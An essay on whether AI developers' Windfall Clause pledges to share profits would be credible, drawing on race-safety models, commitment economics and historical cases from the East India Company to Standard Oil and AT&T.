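Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without the Clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Now suppose the companies pledge half the prize and e_wc is 0.4. The factor is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, which reduces rivalry to about 0.31 and raises safety to 0.64. The prize is worth 0.8 to the winner instead of 1, but the winner is much more likely to survive. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51, and the loser's from 0.2 to 0.35.

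The leader would do better still by pledging more. If it pledged 71% of the prize, it would choose complete safety and its payoff would rise to 0.71. In the paper's main example, which has two companies and the same level of rivalry, both would gain by pledging the entire prize as long as e_wc was no higher than about 0.4. Bova and colleagues also found that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors.

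In one economic model, companies would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who is ahead, because knowing this often gives them a stronger reason to join.

The exception is a leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety anyway. For that company, the Clause costs money and brings no benefit. This appears to be common under the paper's equations. In the main example, each company's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, and the leader chooses complete safety if its lead is at least 0.5, which happens about 56% of the time. "Rarely" therefore seems too strong, and the companies most likely to want out of the Clause are the ones with the biggest leads.

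Even this tests only withdrawal before anyone has won. Once the winner has its AI and has avoided a disaster, the Clause can no longer make it safer. Keeping everything is worth 1 to the winner, while paying leaves it with 1 − τe_wc. In the worked case with half the prize pledged, that is 0.8, so the winner gains 0.2 by breaking its promise. It gains nothing by doing so only if it values the chosen causes as much as its own profits. A company might choose causes that its leaders care about, but, as Leike warned, different people may be in charge by the time the money is due.

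Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a company with a windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings and go back on its word. But they argued that companies have so much to gain from a believable agreement that they will look hard for ways to make one. That is a good reason to search, but the model doesn't show that companies would find a way.

If competitors doubt the promise, they lose some of its benefits even before the race ends. Suppose everyone in the worked case thinks the winner is only 50% likely to pay. A pledge of half the prize then has the same effect as a reliable pledge of a quarter, and the leader's safety falls from 0.64 to 0.48. If nobody believes the promise, the leader's safety falls back to 0.4.

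A newer model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also depends on the winner paying. In the model, when the winner takes nearly everything, companies release their AI early for fear that a competitor will release first. If rivals share the gains equally, that reason to rush disappears. The paper suggests a Windfall Clause as one way to guarantee the runner-up something. But the Clause proposed in 2020 would fund public benefit, so it would reassure a losing company only to the extent that the company valued that benefit.

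Both models also assume that the winner can divide the prize and hand part of it over, although Bova and colleagues noted that the prize could stand for market share or economic power as well as profit. A dominant developer might give away half its profits and keep all of its influence over governments. Its competitors would still have a lot to lose by coming second, and giving the money away would do little to reduce its power over the courts.

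### Why rulers struggle to make promises

Economists studied this problem in governments long before anyone studied it in AI companies. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and rely on their contracts will reach an efficient deal, whoever has the legal rights at the start. In principle, a ruler whose policies waste wealth could make a similar deal, adopting better policies in return for a share of the gains.

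In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that deals in which citizens pay a ruler to change policies or give up power break down because nobody can enforce them against whoever holds power. If the citizens pay first, the ruler can keep both the money and the old policies. If the ruler gives up power first, the citizens can refuse to pay.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, including when some players could commit more than others. The experiment supports the logic, but it cannot show how a company with trillions of dollars at stake would behave.

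The problem Acemoglu describes applies to a company only to the extent that the company resembles a ruler. Courts can hold an ordinary company to its agreements, which helps the company as well as its creditors, because banks lend more readily to borrowers they can sue. The more a government depends on a dominant developer, the less it can enforce agreements against that developer. The company might then find that nobody believes its promises, even when they are sincere.

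Rulers have sometimes solved this problem by accepting limits on their own power. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how the English Crown became a trustworthy borrower. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. They then received no interest for several years and did not get their money back until 1628.

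A ruler who expects to borrow again has an incentive to repay, as in the repeated game. North and Weingast gave two reasons why this incentive often wasn't enough. Rulers tended to turn on their lenders once they found a better source of money. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale. War also made rulers impatient, because a king who might lose his throne cared little about his credit in ten years' time.

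A company that believed it was fighting for survival in an AI race might think the same way. In the repeated model, if it valued a dollar next year at half as much as a dollar this year, the benefits needed to make paying worthwhile would rise from $542 billion to $976 billion a year.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer make laws alone, dismiss judges who displeased it, or change the terms of its loans without Parliament's consent. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. From 1694 the Bank of England handled large loans to the government, and it would have had to stop making payments if the government stopped paying interest. That made it hard for the government to default on an old loan while spending a new one.

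Lenders responded, and government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6% to 8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. Historians still disagree about how much of this the new institutions caused. The 14% rate shows that lenders were wary for several years after the revolution.

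North and Weingast stressed that the arrangement gave both sides a reason to honor it. Parliament had just replaced one king, so it could plausibly threaten to remove another. In return for William III's cooperation, it gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war with France. Parliament also represented the wealthy, so the people who held the veto had money at stake. A veto held by officials who owed their careers to the Crown would have protected lenders much less.

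A wealth-sharing agreement could copy some of these features. The recipients could veto changes to its terms, and some of the company's revenue could go into a separate account before managers could spend it. But William needed Parliament's money and could lose his throne, while a dominant developer might have plenty of money and no body like Parliament that could remove its managers.

### Handing over a hostage

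Another way to make a promise believable is to give the other side something valuable that they keep if you break the promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called this a hostage, after the old practice of rulers exchanging family members to secure a treaty.

In Williamson's main example, a supplier has to buy special machines to fill one customer's order, and the machines are worth little for anything else. If the customer can cancel freely, the supplier will charge more to cover the risk. The supplier can safely charge less if the customer first hands over something worth as much as the machines. The supplier keeps this "hostage" if the order falls through. In the model, the arrangement works perfectly only if the hostage covers the whole investment and the supplier values it as highly as the customer does.

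An AI company could likewise deposit money or other assets that it would lose if it failed to pay. In the one-year test, losing the deposit would add to the company's other losses. At even odds and with no other costs, the deposit would have to be worth at least $244 billion to the company. It would also have to be held where the company couldn't easily recover it, or the company could default and then fight to get it back.

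The holder of such a valuable hostage might misuse it. Williamson warned that a supplier could provoke a breach, or rely on a technicality, to keep what the customer had handed over. A government holding $244 billion of a company's money would face the same temptation. Williamson's example was a king who loves two daughters equally and should offer the ugly one as a hostage, since the other side will be less tempted to keep her. A company could similarly offer an asset that mattered a great deal to it but was of little use to anyone else. That would reduce the risk of seizure, but if the company defaulted, the public would be left with something it could hardly use or sell.

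The company also has to believe whoever holds the hostage would carry out the threat. Suppose the hostage were the company's licence to operate. If hospitals and banks relied on its AI, cancelling the licence would hurt the public as well as the company, so the company might expect no government to do it.

Timing is another difficulty. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargains between humans and advanced AI systems, but part of its reasoning also applies to companies. A commitment is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage, because the party it binds may later be able to outthink those enforcing it.

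An AI company would have to hand over the hostage before the windfall, when it may not have anything close to $244 billion. It could promise to add to the hostage as it grew, but it would have to keep that promise too. A hostage that gained value along with the company, such as a block of its shares, would make the second promise unnecessary.

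## Historical companies that agreed to pay governments a share of their wealth

Governments have made wealth-sharing deals with powerful companies before. In 1767, Britain's East India Company promised the state £400,000 a year, but it defaulted within about five years. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company owed Persia 16% of its profits and disputed the amount for decades. In 1998, American tobacco companies agreed to pay most US states every year forever, and they are still paying.

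These three cases are useful mainly for showing how payments fail in practice and what a government can do when they fail. We cannot infer from them how often companies keep such promises, since three cases are too few and these are famous partly for the trouble they caused. Nor can we infer what a dominant developer would do, because none of the companies was ever stronger than every government it dealt with.

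### The East India Company

The East India Company was a private company with a legal monopoly on British trade with Asia. In 1765, after its army defeated the local rulers, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Robert Clive, its governor there, told the directors to expect a net gain of about £1.65 million a year.

Ministers in London argued that the territory the East India Company had conquered belonged to the Crown. The two sides left that question open and agreed that the Company would keep the tax revenue and pay the state £400,000 a year, about a quarter of the gain Clive had forecast. The first agreement covered two years, and in 1769 they renewed it for five more. The people of Bengal, whose taxes were meant to fund the payments, had no part in the deal.

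The state had the stronger legal position because Parliament could change or end the Company's privileges. It had used that power to raise money before. In the 1690s, according to *The Government of India*, a digest of the laws on British rule there, the Company offered to lend the state £700,000 in return for a monopoly secured by law. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Montagu, wanted more money and backed a rival company.

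But many of the people with power over the Company also had money in it. *The Regulating Act for India, 1773*, a short history of the crisis, reports that many influential people held shares. Charles Townshend, the Chancellor in 1767, speculated in the Company's stock while the government was negotiating with it. *From Ledger to Budget*, a study of British finance in India, describes members of Parliament and prime ministers as deeply involved in the Company's finances after 1767. These stakes did not always make Parliament lenient. When stockholders voted themselves a 12.5% dividend in 1767, Parliament limited it to 10%.

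The East India Company's 1769 agreement with the state let its dividend return in steps to 12.5%, which would cost £400,000 a year, the same as its payment to the state. The agreement also reduced the state's payment if the dividend fell below 10%, and ended it if the dividend fell to 6%. Ministers and stockholders therefore both had a reason to keep the Company paying, whether or not it could afford to.

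It could not. According to a complaint from the time in the Georgian Papers Programme, a digital archive, the Company had paid off almost all of its roughly £900,000 of bond debt in Bengal by 1767, then borrowed nearly £1.5 million more in peacetime. Bowen (2009), in *The East India Company crisis of 1772*, pointed to the Company's staff in Bengal, who issued far more bills of exchange than the directors allowed. The Company had to pay each bill in cash in London. *The Regulating Act for India, 1773* puts more weight on America, where smugglers of Dutch tea had taken most of the market and left the Company with 15 million pounds of unsold tea. A severe famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in London made things worse.

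By 1772 the East India Company could not pay the state the £400,000 it owed each year, and it also owed money to the Bank of England. The state was now in the stronger position, but it could not collect money the Company did not have. In 1773 the state lent the Company £1.4 million, equal to three and a half years of payments, and suspended the payments until the Company had repaid the loan and reduced its other debts.

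The state took control instead. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* says the Company recognised the state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories in exchange for the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of those territories. Parliament also limited the Company's dividend to 6% while the loan was outstanding.

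Parliament tried again when it renewed the Company's charter in 1793. The Company was to pay £500,000 a year from its surplus, but only after it had covered its costs, paid down debt and given stockholders a 10% dividend. Wars in India and with France used up the surplus, and the state received very little. Because the state was to be paid last, the Company hardly needed to break the agreement to avoid paying.

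The Windfall Clause would avoid the mistake of the 1767 agreement because it doesn't require a fixed payment. It is more exposed to the problem with the 1793 agreement, because an AI company could spend its surplus on computing power much as the East India Company spent its surplus on wars.

Britain eventually imposed its will on the East India Company. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. The Company had a larger army than many countries, but its legal existence and its stockholders were in London, under Parliament's authority.

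### The Anglo-Persian Oil Company

In 1901 the Shah of Persia (now Iran) gave the British investor William Knox D'Arcy the right to look for oil across 480,000 square miles for sixty years. In return, according to *D'Arcy Concession (1901)*, Persia received £20,000 in cash, shares worth the same amount, and a promise of 16% of annual net profits. Persia needed money, and D'Arcy took the risk of finding nothing. He had spent most of his capital by 1905, three years before the drillers struck oil.

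The Anglo-Persian Oil Company took over the concession in 1909 and paid its first royalty in 1913, according to Malek in *History of Iran*. The next year Britain, one of the most powerful states in the world, bought a majority of the company that owed Persia royalties, to secure fuel for its navy. The navy got its oil at a discount, which reduced the profits from which Persia drew its 16%.

The concession did not explain how to calculate net profits. The Qatar Digital Library, which publishes British records on the Gulf, calls the wording "unsophisticated". One of those records, *F 80 File 82/34 I APOC Concession*, describes the resulting arguments as unsurprising, because the business had expanded in every direction and its accounts had become more complex. The company now refined, shipped and sold oil, partly through subsidiaries. Persia wanted a share of the profit from every stage, while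 the company preferred to count as little of that profit as possible.

The company also stopped paying royalties during the First World War. Saboteurs had damaged its pipeline, and it blamed Persia, put the cost at £614,000 and refused to pay until Persia settled the claim, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. An investigation begun by Persia's financial adviser, Sydney Armitage-Smith, found that the company had underpaid and made unreasonable demands. In 1920 the company dropped its claims and paid £1 million to clear the arrears.

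Armitage-Smith's agreement was less favorable to Persia than it looks. He was a Treasury official on loan from the British government, which owned most of the company. The agreement excluded shipping profits from the 16%. It also moved disputes from arbitrators in Tehran to an accountant in London, according to Qatar Digital Library's *File 82/34 II (F 94) APOC Concession*. Lawyers whose opinion is in the same file tentatively concluded that he had exceeded his powers by changing the concession at Persia's expense. A later complaint, in Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 28/48 'Persia. Anglo-Persian Oil Company; Relations with Persian Govt.'*, was that the terms were bad for Persia and that the company had not kept to them.

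Output grew from 1.7 million tonnes in 1921 to 7.1 million in 1933, according to Shana (2020), the Iranian oil ministry's news service. Persia's income did not keep up, and in the Depression its royalty fell from about £1.29 million for 1930 to about £307,000 for 1931. Reza Shah, the new ruler, cancelled the concession in November 1932. Britain complained to the League of Nations and sent warships to the Gulf, and the two sides agreed new terms the following spring.

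| Year | What the company owed | What each side could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 16% of net profits | D'Arcy could take his money elsewhere, and Persia had few other offers |
| 1920 | 16% of net profits, excluding shipping, plus £1 million for arrears | The company was holding back royalties, and Persia depended on British advice |
| 1933 | 4 shillings a ton plus 20% of dividends above £671,250, with a minimum of £750,000 a year | Persia could shut the company out, and Britain could use its navy |
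| 1954 | Half the profits of a new group of companies | Iran held the oilfields, and foreign companies controlled the tankers and markets |

The royalty per ton was easier to check than a share of profits, and the minimum protected Persia against another bad year. In return, Persia moved the end of the company's concession from 1961 to 1993. But the company's directors still set its dividends, and in the late 1940s the British government pressed companies to hold dividends down. By 1950 the company was paying Britain far more in tax than it paid Iran in royalties.

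Iran nationalised the company's operations in 1951, under Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. The government then had the wells, the pipelines and the world's largest refinery, none of which the company could move. But the company withdrew its British staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and the other big oil companies stayed away. Iran's oil production fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 11 million in 1952.

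Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice. In July 1952 the court ruled by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, because the 1933 concession was a contract between a government and a company, not a treaty between states. The ruling hurt the company, but the same limit on the court's jurisdiction could hurt a government. If an AI developer promised money to a foreign country and then refused to pay, the country could not sue it there, because the court hears only cases between states. The country would need a domestic court or an arbitration clause.

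Force and politics settled the dispute. In August 1953 American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Mossadegh. The next year a consortium of Western companies took over production and agreed to give Iran half the profits. The old company, soon renamed British Petroleum, kept 40% of the consortium. Iran still formally owned the oil, but it could not audit the consortium's books or appoint anyone to its board, so the argument about how to count profits could easily have started again.

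Iran's share of profits roughly tripled between 1901 and 1954, but nationalisation was not the only cause. Saudi Arabia had negotiated an equal split with its American oil company in December 1950, without losing years of exports. After that, no Iranian government could have accepted much less than half.

### The tobacco settlement

American smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against cigarette companies between the mid-1950s and 1994, and the companies generally won, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). States then began suing to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46, along with Washington, D.C. and five territories, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies. The states gave up their claims over those costs, and the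 companies agreed to restrict their advertising and make annual payments in perpetuity.

The companies had paid these states $176.4 billion by 21 April 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids put the total at $208.4 billion by 2025 with the four other states included. No company has abandoned the agreement as a whole, which makes it the best evidence here that a very large promise can last for decades.

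An independent auditor calculates the payment each year. The *Master Settlement Agreement*, published by the California Attorney General, sets a base amount of $4.5 billion for 2000 and $9 billion from 2018. The auditor raises this by inflation or 3% a year, whichever is higher, and lowers it as cigarette sales fall below their 1997 level. According to a Kentucky Legislature briefing, the reduction for lower sales is smaller if the companies' operating income has grown faster than inflation since 1996, so the states recover some money when companies sell fewer cigarettes at a higher profit.

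The companies promised to make payments for ever, but the payments have shrunk because sales have fallen much faster than prices have risen. *2026 Tobacco MSA Forecast* (Dohrman, 2026), a memo for Colorado's legislature, reported that sales dropped by more than 10% in 2024. Combined with a 3% inflation adjustment, a 10% fall in sales reduces the payment by about 7%, and Colorado's payment fell by 7.2% in 2025. The national total peaked at $7.6 billion in 2009, and the total for 2026 was $5.1 billion as of 21 April.

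#### Arguments over reductions

The agreement also protects companies that sign it from being undercut by those that don't. If the signatories' combined market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, their payment drops by 3% for each point beyond those two, with a different rate for very large losses. A fall of seven points would cut the payment by 15%. The reduction applies only if a firm of economists finds that the agreement was a significant cause of the loss.

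A state can avoid the cut to its payment by passing and diligently enforcing a law that makes non-signatories put money aside too. CNMI Attorney General's *Escrow Agreement* (2019), a form from the Northern Mariana Islands, has non-signatories pay into a restricted account. States that enforce their law keep their full payment, and their share of the cut shifts to states that don't.

The companies and the states have argued over the word "diligently" for more than twenty years. The companies have challenged one state after another and have often withheld the disputed money or paid it into escrow. Arbitrators did not rule on the 2003 reductions until 2013, when they found that nine states had enforced their laws and six had not. In 2025, Washington State settled its disputes for the years up to 2015. Reynolds and other manufacturers paid it $277 million and Philip Morris paid about $66 million,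 according to Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal* (2025). Disputes over later years are still in arbitration.

Many states have preferred to take a smaller sum now. Dohrman reported that states in one group settlement received between 54% and 75% of the disputed payments from 2004 to 2017. Colorado has agreed to give up 25% of each disputed reduction through 2027, which cost it $6.1 million, or about 7%, of an $83.2 million base payment in 2025. The companies have therefore saved a little money but still paid most of the bill.

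The tobacco companies keep looking for other deductions. Baltimore is suing them over the environmental damage from discarded cigarette filters, and they wanted to subtract any damages from what they owe Maryland under the agreement. A Maryland court refused to allow this, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Maryland Court Rules Tobacco Companies Can’t Offset Litter Lawsuit* (2026). The agreement was 28 years old by then, and the state's lawyers said no American court had considered the question before.

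#### Selling the brands

The tobacco industry also had a real case like John Bridge's example, in which company A sells its most valuable technology to company B, which never signed the agreement. Reynolds agreed in 2014 to sell four cigarette brands, including Winston and Kool, to ITG Brands for about $7 billion. It then stopped paying Florida, one of the four states with a separate settlement, for cigarettes sold under those brands. ITG had promised Reynolds to use "reasonable best efforts" to join the Florida settlement, according to Tobacco Reporter's *ITG Liable for Florida Settlement Payments*, but it did not pay Florida either.

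Florida sued and won, and by the time the last state appeal ended in 2020, it was due $92 million immediately and about $30 million a year afterwards, according to the Florida Attorney General's *AG Moody Wins Tobacco Case Securing $90M* (2020). Reynolds then had to recover the money from ITG. The courts ordered ITG to pay Reynolds more than $251 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Delaware High Court Orders ITG to Pay Reynolds $251 Million* (2025), and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that judgment in *ITG Brands, LLC v. Reynolds American Inc* (2025).

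Philip Morris is suing Reynolds, arguing that the sale changed the profit adjustment in Florida and saved Reynolds $112.8 million at its competitors' expense. The two companies were still arguing in November 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Reynolds Seeks Dismissal of Lawsuit Over $112M Tobacco Settlement* (2026).

Florida had some advantages that the counterparty in Bridge's example would lack. Reynolds was still in business and could afford to pay, and the court could count cigarettes instead of guessing what the brands might earn one day. A brand also stays recognisable after a sale, because its name is what the buyer is paying for. But the buyer of an AI model could retrain it or use it to build a replacement, and a court would have to decide whether the agreement still covered the new model.

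The national agreement has tighter rules on transfers. The *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), as published by the signatory R.J. Reynolds, requires 20 days' notice before a company disposes of 5% or more of its assets. If an affiliate takes over selling one of a company's old brands, it also takes on the duties that go with the brand, and a court can order specific performance. Otherwise, affiliates are responsible for a signatory's payments only where the law on fraudulent transfers applies. The Windfall Clause would go further by covering the whole corporate group.

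#### Why the companies pay, and what it does to the states

Keeping this promise cost the tobacco companies less than the total they paid. Soon after signing, the largest raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers covered much of the bill. Their rivals faced similar costs because of the escrow laws. A share of profits is harder to pass on to customers. A company that must hand over 20% of its profit still earns the most by charging the same price as before, so its shareholders bear the cost.

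The states also kept something like the hostage Williamson described. If a signatory goes bankrupt and stops paying, a large enough majority of the states can cancel the company's protection from their old claims and sue again. A charity that receives a developer's promise as a gift would have no such claims to revive.

The money owed to the states has also changed their interests. By 2010, 18 states, Washington, D.C. and three territories had raised $40 billion by selling bonds backed by future payments, according to the Public Health Law Center. Illinois sold most of its rights to a special public body, the Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority (2017), which issued bonds against them. These bonds are harder to repay if people quit smoking faster than forecast.

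In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment to the states. More than thirty states, which had sued the tobacco industry only a few years earlier, then asked the court to accept a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

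Most of the money also did not go to the cause that had justified the lawsuits. The agreement's stated aim was to reduce youth smoking, but it did not specify how legislatures should spend the payments. For the 2026 financial year, states are spending 3.4% of their $21.7 billion in tobacco revenue, including taxes, on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*.

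A government that relied on a developer's profits could come to behave in the same way. It might hesitate to break up the company, restrict a dangerous product or let injured people sue for large damages, because each of these would reduce its own income. The company could get this protection just by continuing its payments, without bribing anyone.

### Who gains power after signing

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon named the pattern in the oil case the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company invests, it has the money and the expertise, and it can choose between countries, so a government offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine or a pipeline, it cannot move it. The government now knows that the project works, and its own people may have learned to run it. The government can then demand more, and the company will usually accept, because a smaller profit is better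 than abandoning the investment.

A company that expects a government to change the terms later will try to protect itself. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, argued that it has an incentive to influence the host country's politics by any means it can. Investment treaties can also protect it, because they limit a government's ability to change the deal. In their model, a few poor countries that sign such treaties can push all the others into signing, and all of them end up worse off.

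Fixed assets give a government power over a company only if the government can use them without the company's help, so Vernon's argument did not hold in Iran. Iran seized the company's large investments there, but the company and its allies still controlled the ships and the buyers.

Data centres look the most like oil wells. They cost billions of dollars and depend on local electricity and cooling, and a government can send police to seize them. But their chips go out of date within a few years, whereas Iran's wells could produce for decades. A government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips, perhaps from the companies it had frightened off. A company that builds new data centres every year can also threaten to build the next one elsewhere.

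The models themselves are easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and would fit on a portable drive. A company could keep copies in several countries. A government might seize a copy, but it would become outdated if the company kept improving its own. Running a model for millions of people would still take many chips, which is one reason data centres matter more than the files.

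Staff fall somewhere in between. Iran could not make British engineers stay, and no democracy could easily force AI researchers to work for it. But most researchers have homes and families where they are, so a company that tried to move abroad in a hurry would probably lose many of them. The company might need them less if AI did most of its research.

Customers are the hardest asset for a company to move. The tobacco companies could not leave the United States and take American smokers with them. A large country can similarly threaten to shut an AI developer out of its market, but that threat is strong only while the country has other suppliers to turn to.

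The companies Vernon described had the most bargaining power when they signed and lost some of it as they built. A developer that signs a wealth-sharing agreement early could instead grow more powerful every year. It could then demand better terms, unless its need for electricity, chips and customers grew as fast as its power.

Even if that need grew, it would help only some governments. The United States could threaten a developer that has offices, data centres and customers there. Many poorer countries have no large data centres to seize and too few paying customers to matter to the company. They are among the places a worldwide Windfall Clause is meant to help, but they would have to rely on somebody else to collect the money.

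## What happened to promises and court orders as companies gained market power

Even a government can struggle to make a dominant company based in its own country keep its commitments. Standard Oil, AT&T and Facebook were all American companies subject to American courts, and each was ordered to change how it did business. Standard Oil avoided most of the effect of an 1892 order from Ohio. AT&T largely obeyed a 1956 decree for 28 years and stayed dominant. Facebook, according to US regulators, broke a 2012 privacy order within four months.

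These duties governed conduct, and none required a company to share its profits. But a wealth-sharing agreement would also have to bind a company for decades while it grew, and some of these duties lasted much longer than others.

### Standard Oil

In 1882 the owners of about forty oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees, led by John D. Rockefeller, who ran the companies as one business. In return the owners received trust certificates, which paid dividends from the combined profits. The trustees held all but seven of the 35,000 shares in one of the companies, Standard Oil of Ohio.

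The journalist Ida Tarbell, one of Standard Oil's best-known critics, published a history of the company in 1904. In *Chapter 14*, republished by the Observatory, she wrote that Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, found the trust agreement printed in a fifty-cent book. He sued in 1890, asking the court to dissolve Standard Oil of Ohio. Marcus Hanna, a powerful Ohio Republican and a friend of Rockefeller, wrote to Watson to object. A later attorney general alleged six attempts to bribe Watson as well, but Watson continued the case.

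Watson won most of what he wanted. In *State v. Standard Oil Co*, decided in March 1892, the Ohio Supreme Court held that the trust was an unlawful attempt at monopoly and that Standard Oil of Ohio had no power to take part in it. The court let the company keep its charter, the state's permission to exist as a corporation, but barred it from recognising the transfer of its shares to the trustees, paying them dividends or letting them vote.

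The company's lawyer promised to wind up the entire trust but asked for time to trace the owners of the certificates. The chief justice replied in an informal note that the court would not interfere as long as those in control seemed to be making "an honest effort". The note, as Tarbell quoted it, set no deadline.

#### Five years of winding up

By November 1892 Rockefeller and the other trustees had swapped their own certificates for shares in each of the twenty companies that now made up the business, which left the same people in control of all twenty. The trust's lawyer had already assured certificate holders that the companies would carry on as before and everyone's share of the earnings would stay the same.

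The other holders had little reason to swap their trust certificates for company shares. According to *Chapter 18* of Tarbell's history, also republished by the Observatory, a holder needed 194½ trust shares, worth about $66,000, to get one full share in each company. Anyone with fewer received fractional shares, which paid no dividends, while the old certificates still did. An Ohio court also ruled that the certificates were exempt from tax because the trust was unlawful. The number of shares still in the trust stayed at 477,881, or 49% of the original total, for almost four years.

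George Rice, an independent refiner who had fought Standard Oil for years, noticed that nothing was happening. He asked to swap a single share and, after a long correspondence, received tiny fractions of shares in the various companies. Rice took his evidence to the new attorney general, Frank Monnett, who began proceedings for contempt of court in November 1897. Holders had swapped only one share, Rice's, in the five years before the proceedings began, but they swapped 100,583 in the three months after.

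The trustees could evidently have moved much faster if they had wanted to. But the contempt case went badly for Ohio. The company refused to hand over its accounts even under court order, saying they might incriminate it. Monnett established that someone had burned sixteen boxes of books from its Cleveland office, but the company insisted they were not the ones he had asked for. In 1899 the judges split three to three on whether the company was in contempt. Monnett's term ended the following January, and his successor dropped the related lawsuits.

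By then the business had moved to New Jersey, which had recently amended its corporation law to suit large combinations. In June 1899 Standard Oil of New Jersey raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its new shares for those of the whole group. This made it a holding company, a corporation that exists mainly to own other corporations. The trust that Ohio had banned no longer existed, but the directors still owned more than half of the stock.

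#### The federal break-up

The federal government, whose power extended beyond Ohio, sued in 1906. In *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911), 19 years after the Ohio order, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the group. The justices counted the company's "tardiness or reluctance" in obeying Ohio as one sign that it had meant to monopolise the industry.

The justices also softened the order. The lower court had given the group thirty days to comply and banned it from trading oil between states until it broke itself up. The Supreme Court extended the deadline to at least six months and lifted the ban, because cutting off so much of the country's oil might seriously hurt the public. Standard Oil got these concessions without threatening anyone, and a developer whose AI ran hospitals might get similar ones the same way.

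The break-up also left Standard Oil's wealth with its existing owners, so breaking up a company can reduce its power without sharing its wealth. The New Jersey company had to distribute its shares in the other companies to its own stockholders, and Rockefeller received shares in each. They soon rose in value and made him richer.

### AT&T

AT&T, by contrast, usually offered the government a promise before a court could impose something worse, and then kept most of what it had promised.

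#### The Kingsbury Commitment

In the early 1900s AT&T was buying up rival telephone companies, had taken control of the telegraph company Western Union, and often refused to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. In December 1913, with an antitrust case looming, its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury promised in a letter to the attorney general that AT&T would sell its stake in Western Union, let independent companies use its long-distance network and stop buying competitors.

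AT&T sold Western Union soon afterwards and began connecting the independents, but its promise not to buy competitors held up less well. The government came to accept purchases that left the balance between AT&T and the independents roughly unchanged. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let federal regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, and AT&T went back to buying rivals. It didn't need to break its promise, because the law had changed and the government no longer wanted to enforce the promise. Many independent companies also supported the Act because it let them sell.

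#### The 1956 decree

By the middle of the century AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of American telephone equipment, and AT&T's local companies bought their equipment only from Western Electric. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing firms.

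The Department of Defense backed AT&T, whose research arm, Bell Labs, had worked on radar and codes during the Second World War and later helped to develop nuclear weapons. With that backing, AT&T got the case suspended in 1952, during the Korean War. The next attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in 1954, and the 1956 settlement broadly followed it.

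The settlement took the form of a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed. It contained two main duties:

- AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already had licensing deals with it, and to license later patents at reasonable rates.
- It had to stay out of every business other than telecommunications.

AT&T kept Western Electric. A congressional committee looked into the negotiations and in 1959 called the decree "devoid of merit". Stanley Barnes, who defended the settlement, thought it was enough to confine AT&T to a business where regulators could control its prices.

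Watzinger and colleagues tested the effect of the free licences by comparing about 4,500 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technical field and number of early citations. They counted how often later patents cited each group to measure how much new work built on those patents. The two groups had similar citation rates until the terms of the decree became known.

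Over the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the decree. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. Watzinger and colleagues put the value of the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars. Citations are a rough measure, since patent examiners add some of them, but the result is consistent with what people in the industry remember. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, for example, credited the antitrust case with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry.

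None of this extra innovation was in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. A start-up could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but AT&T's local companies were the main buyers and refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made. The version of the study that Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues published in 2020 also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

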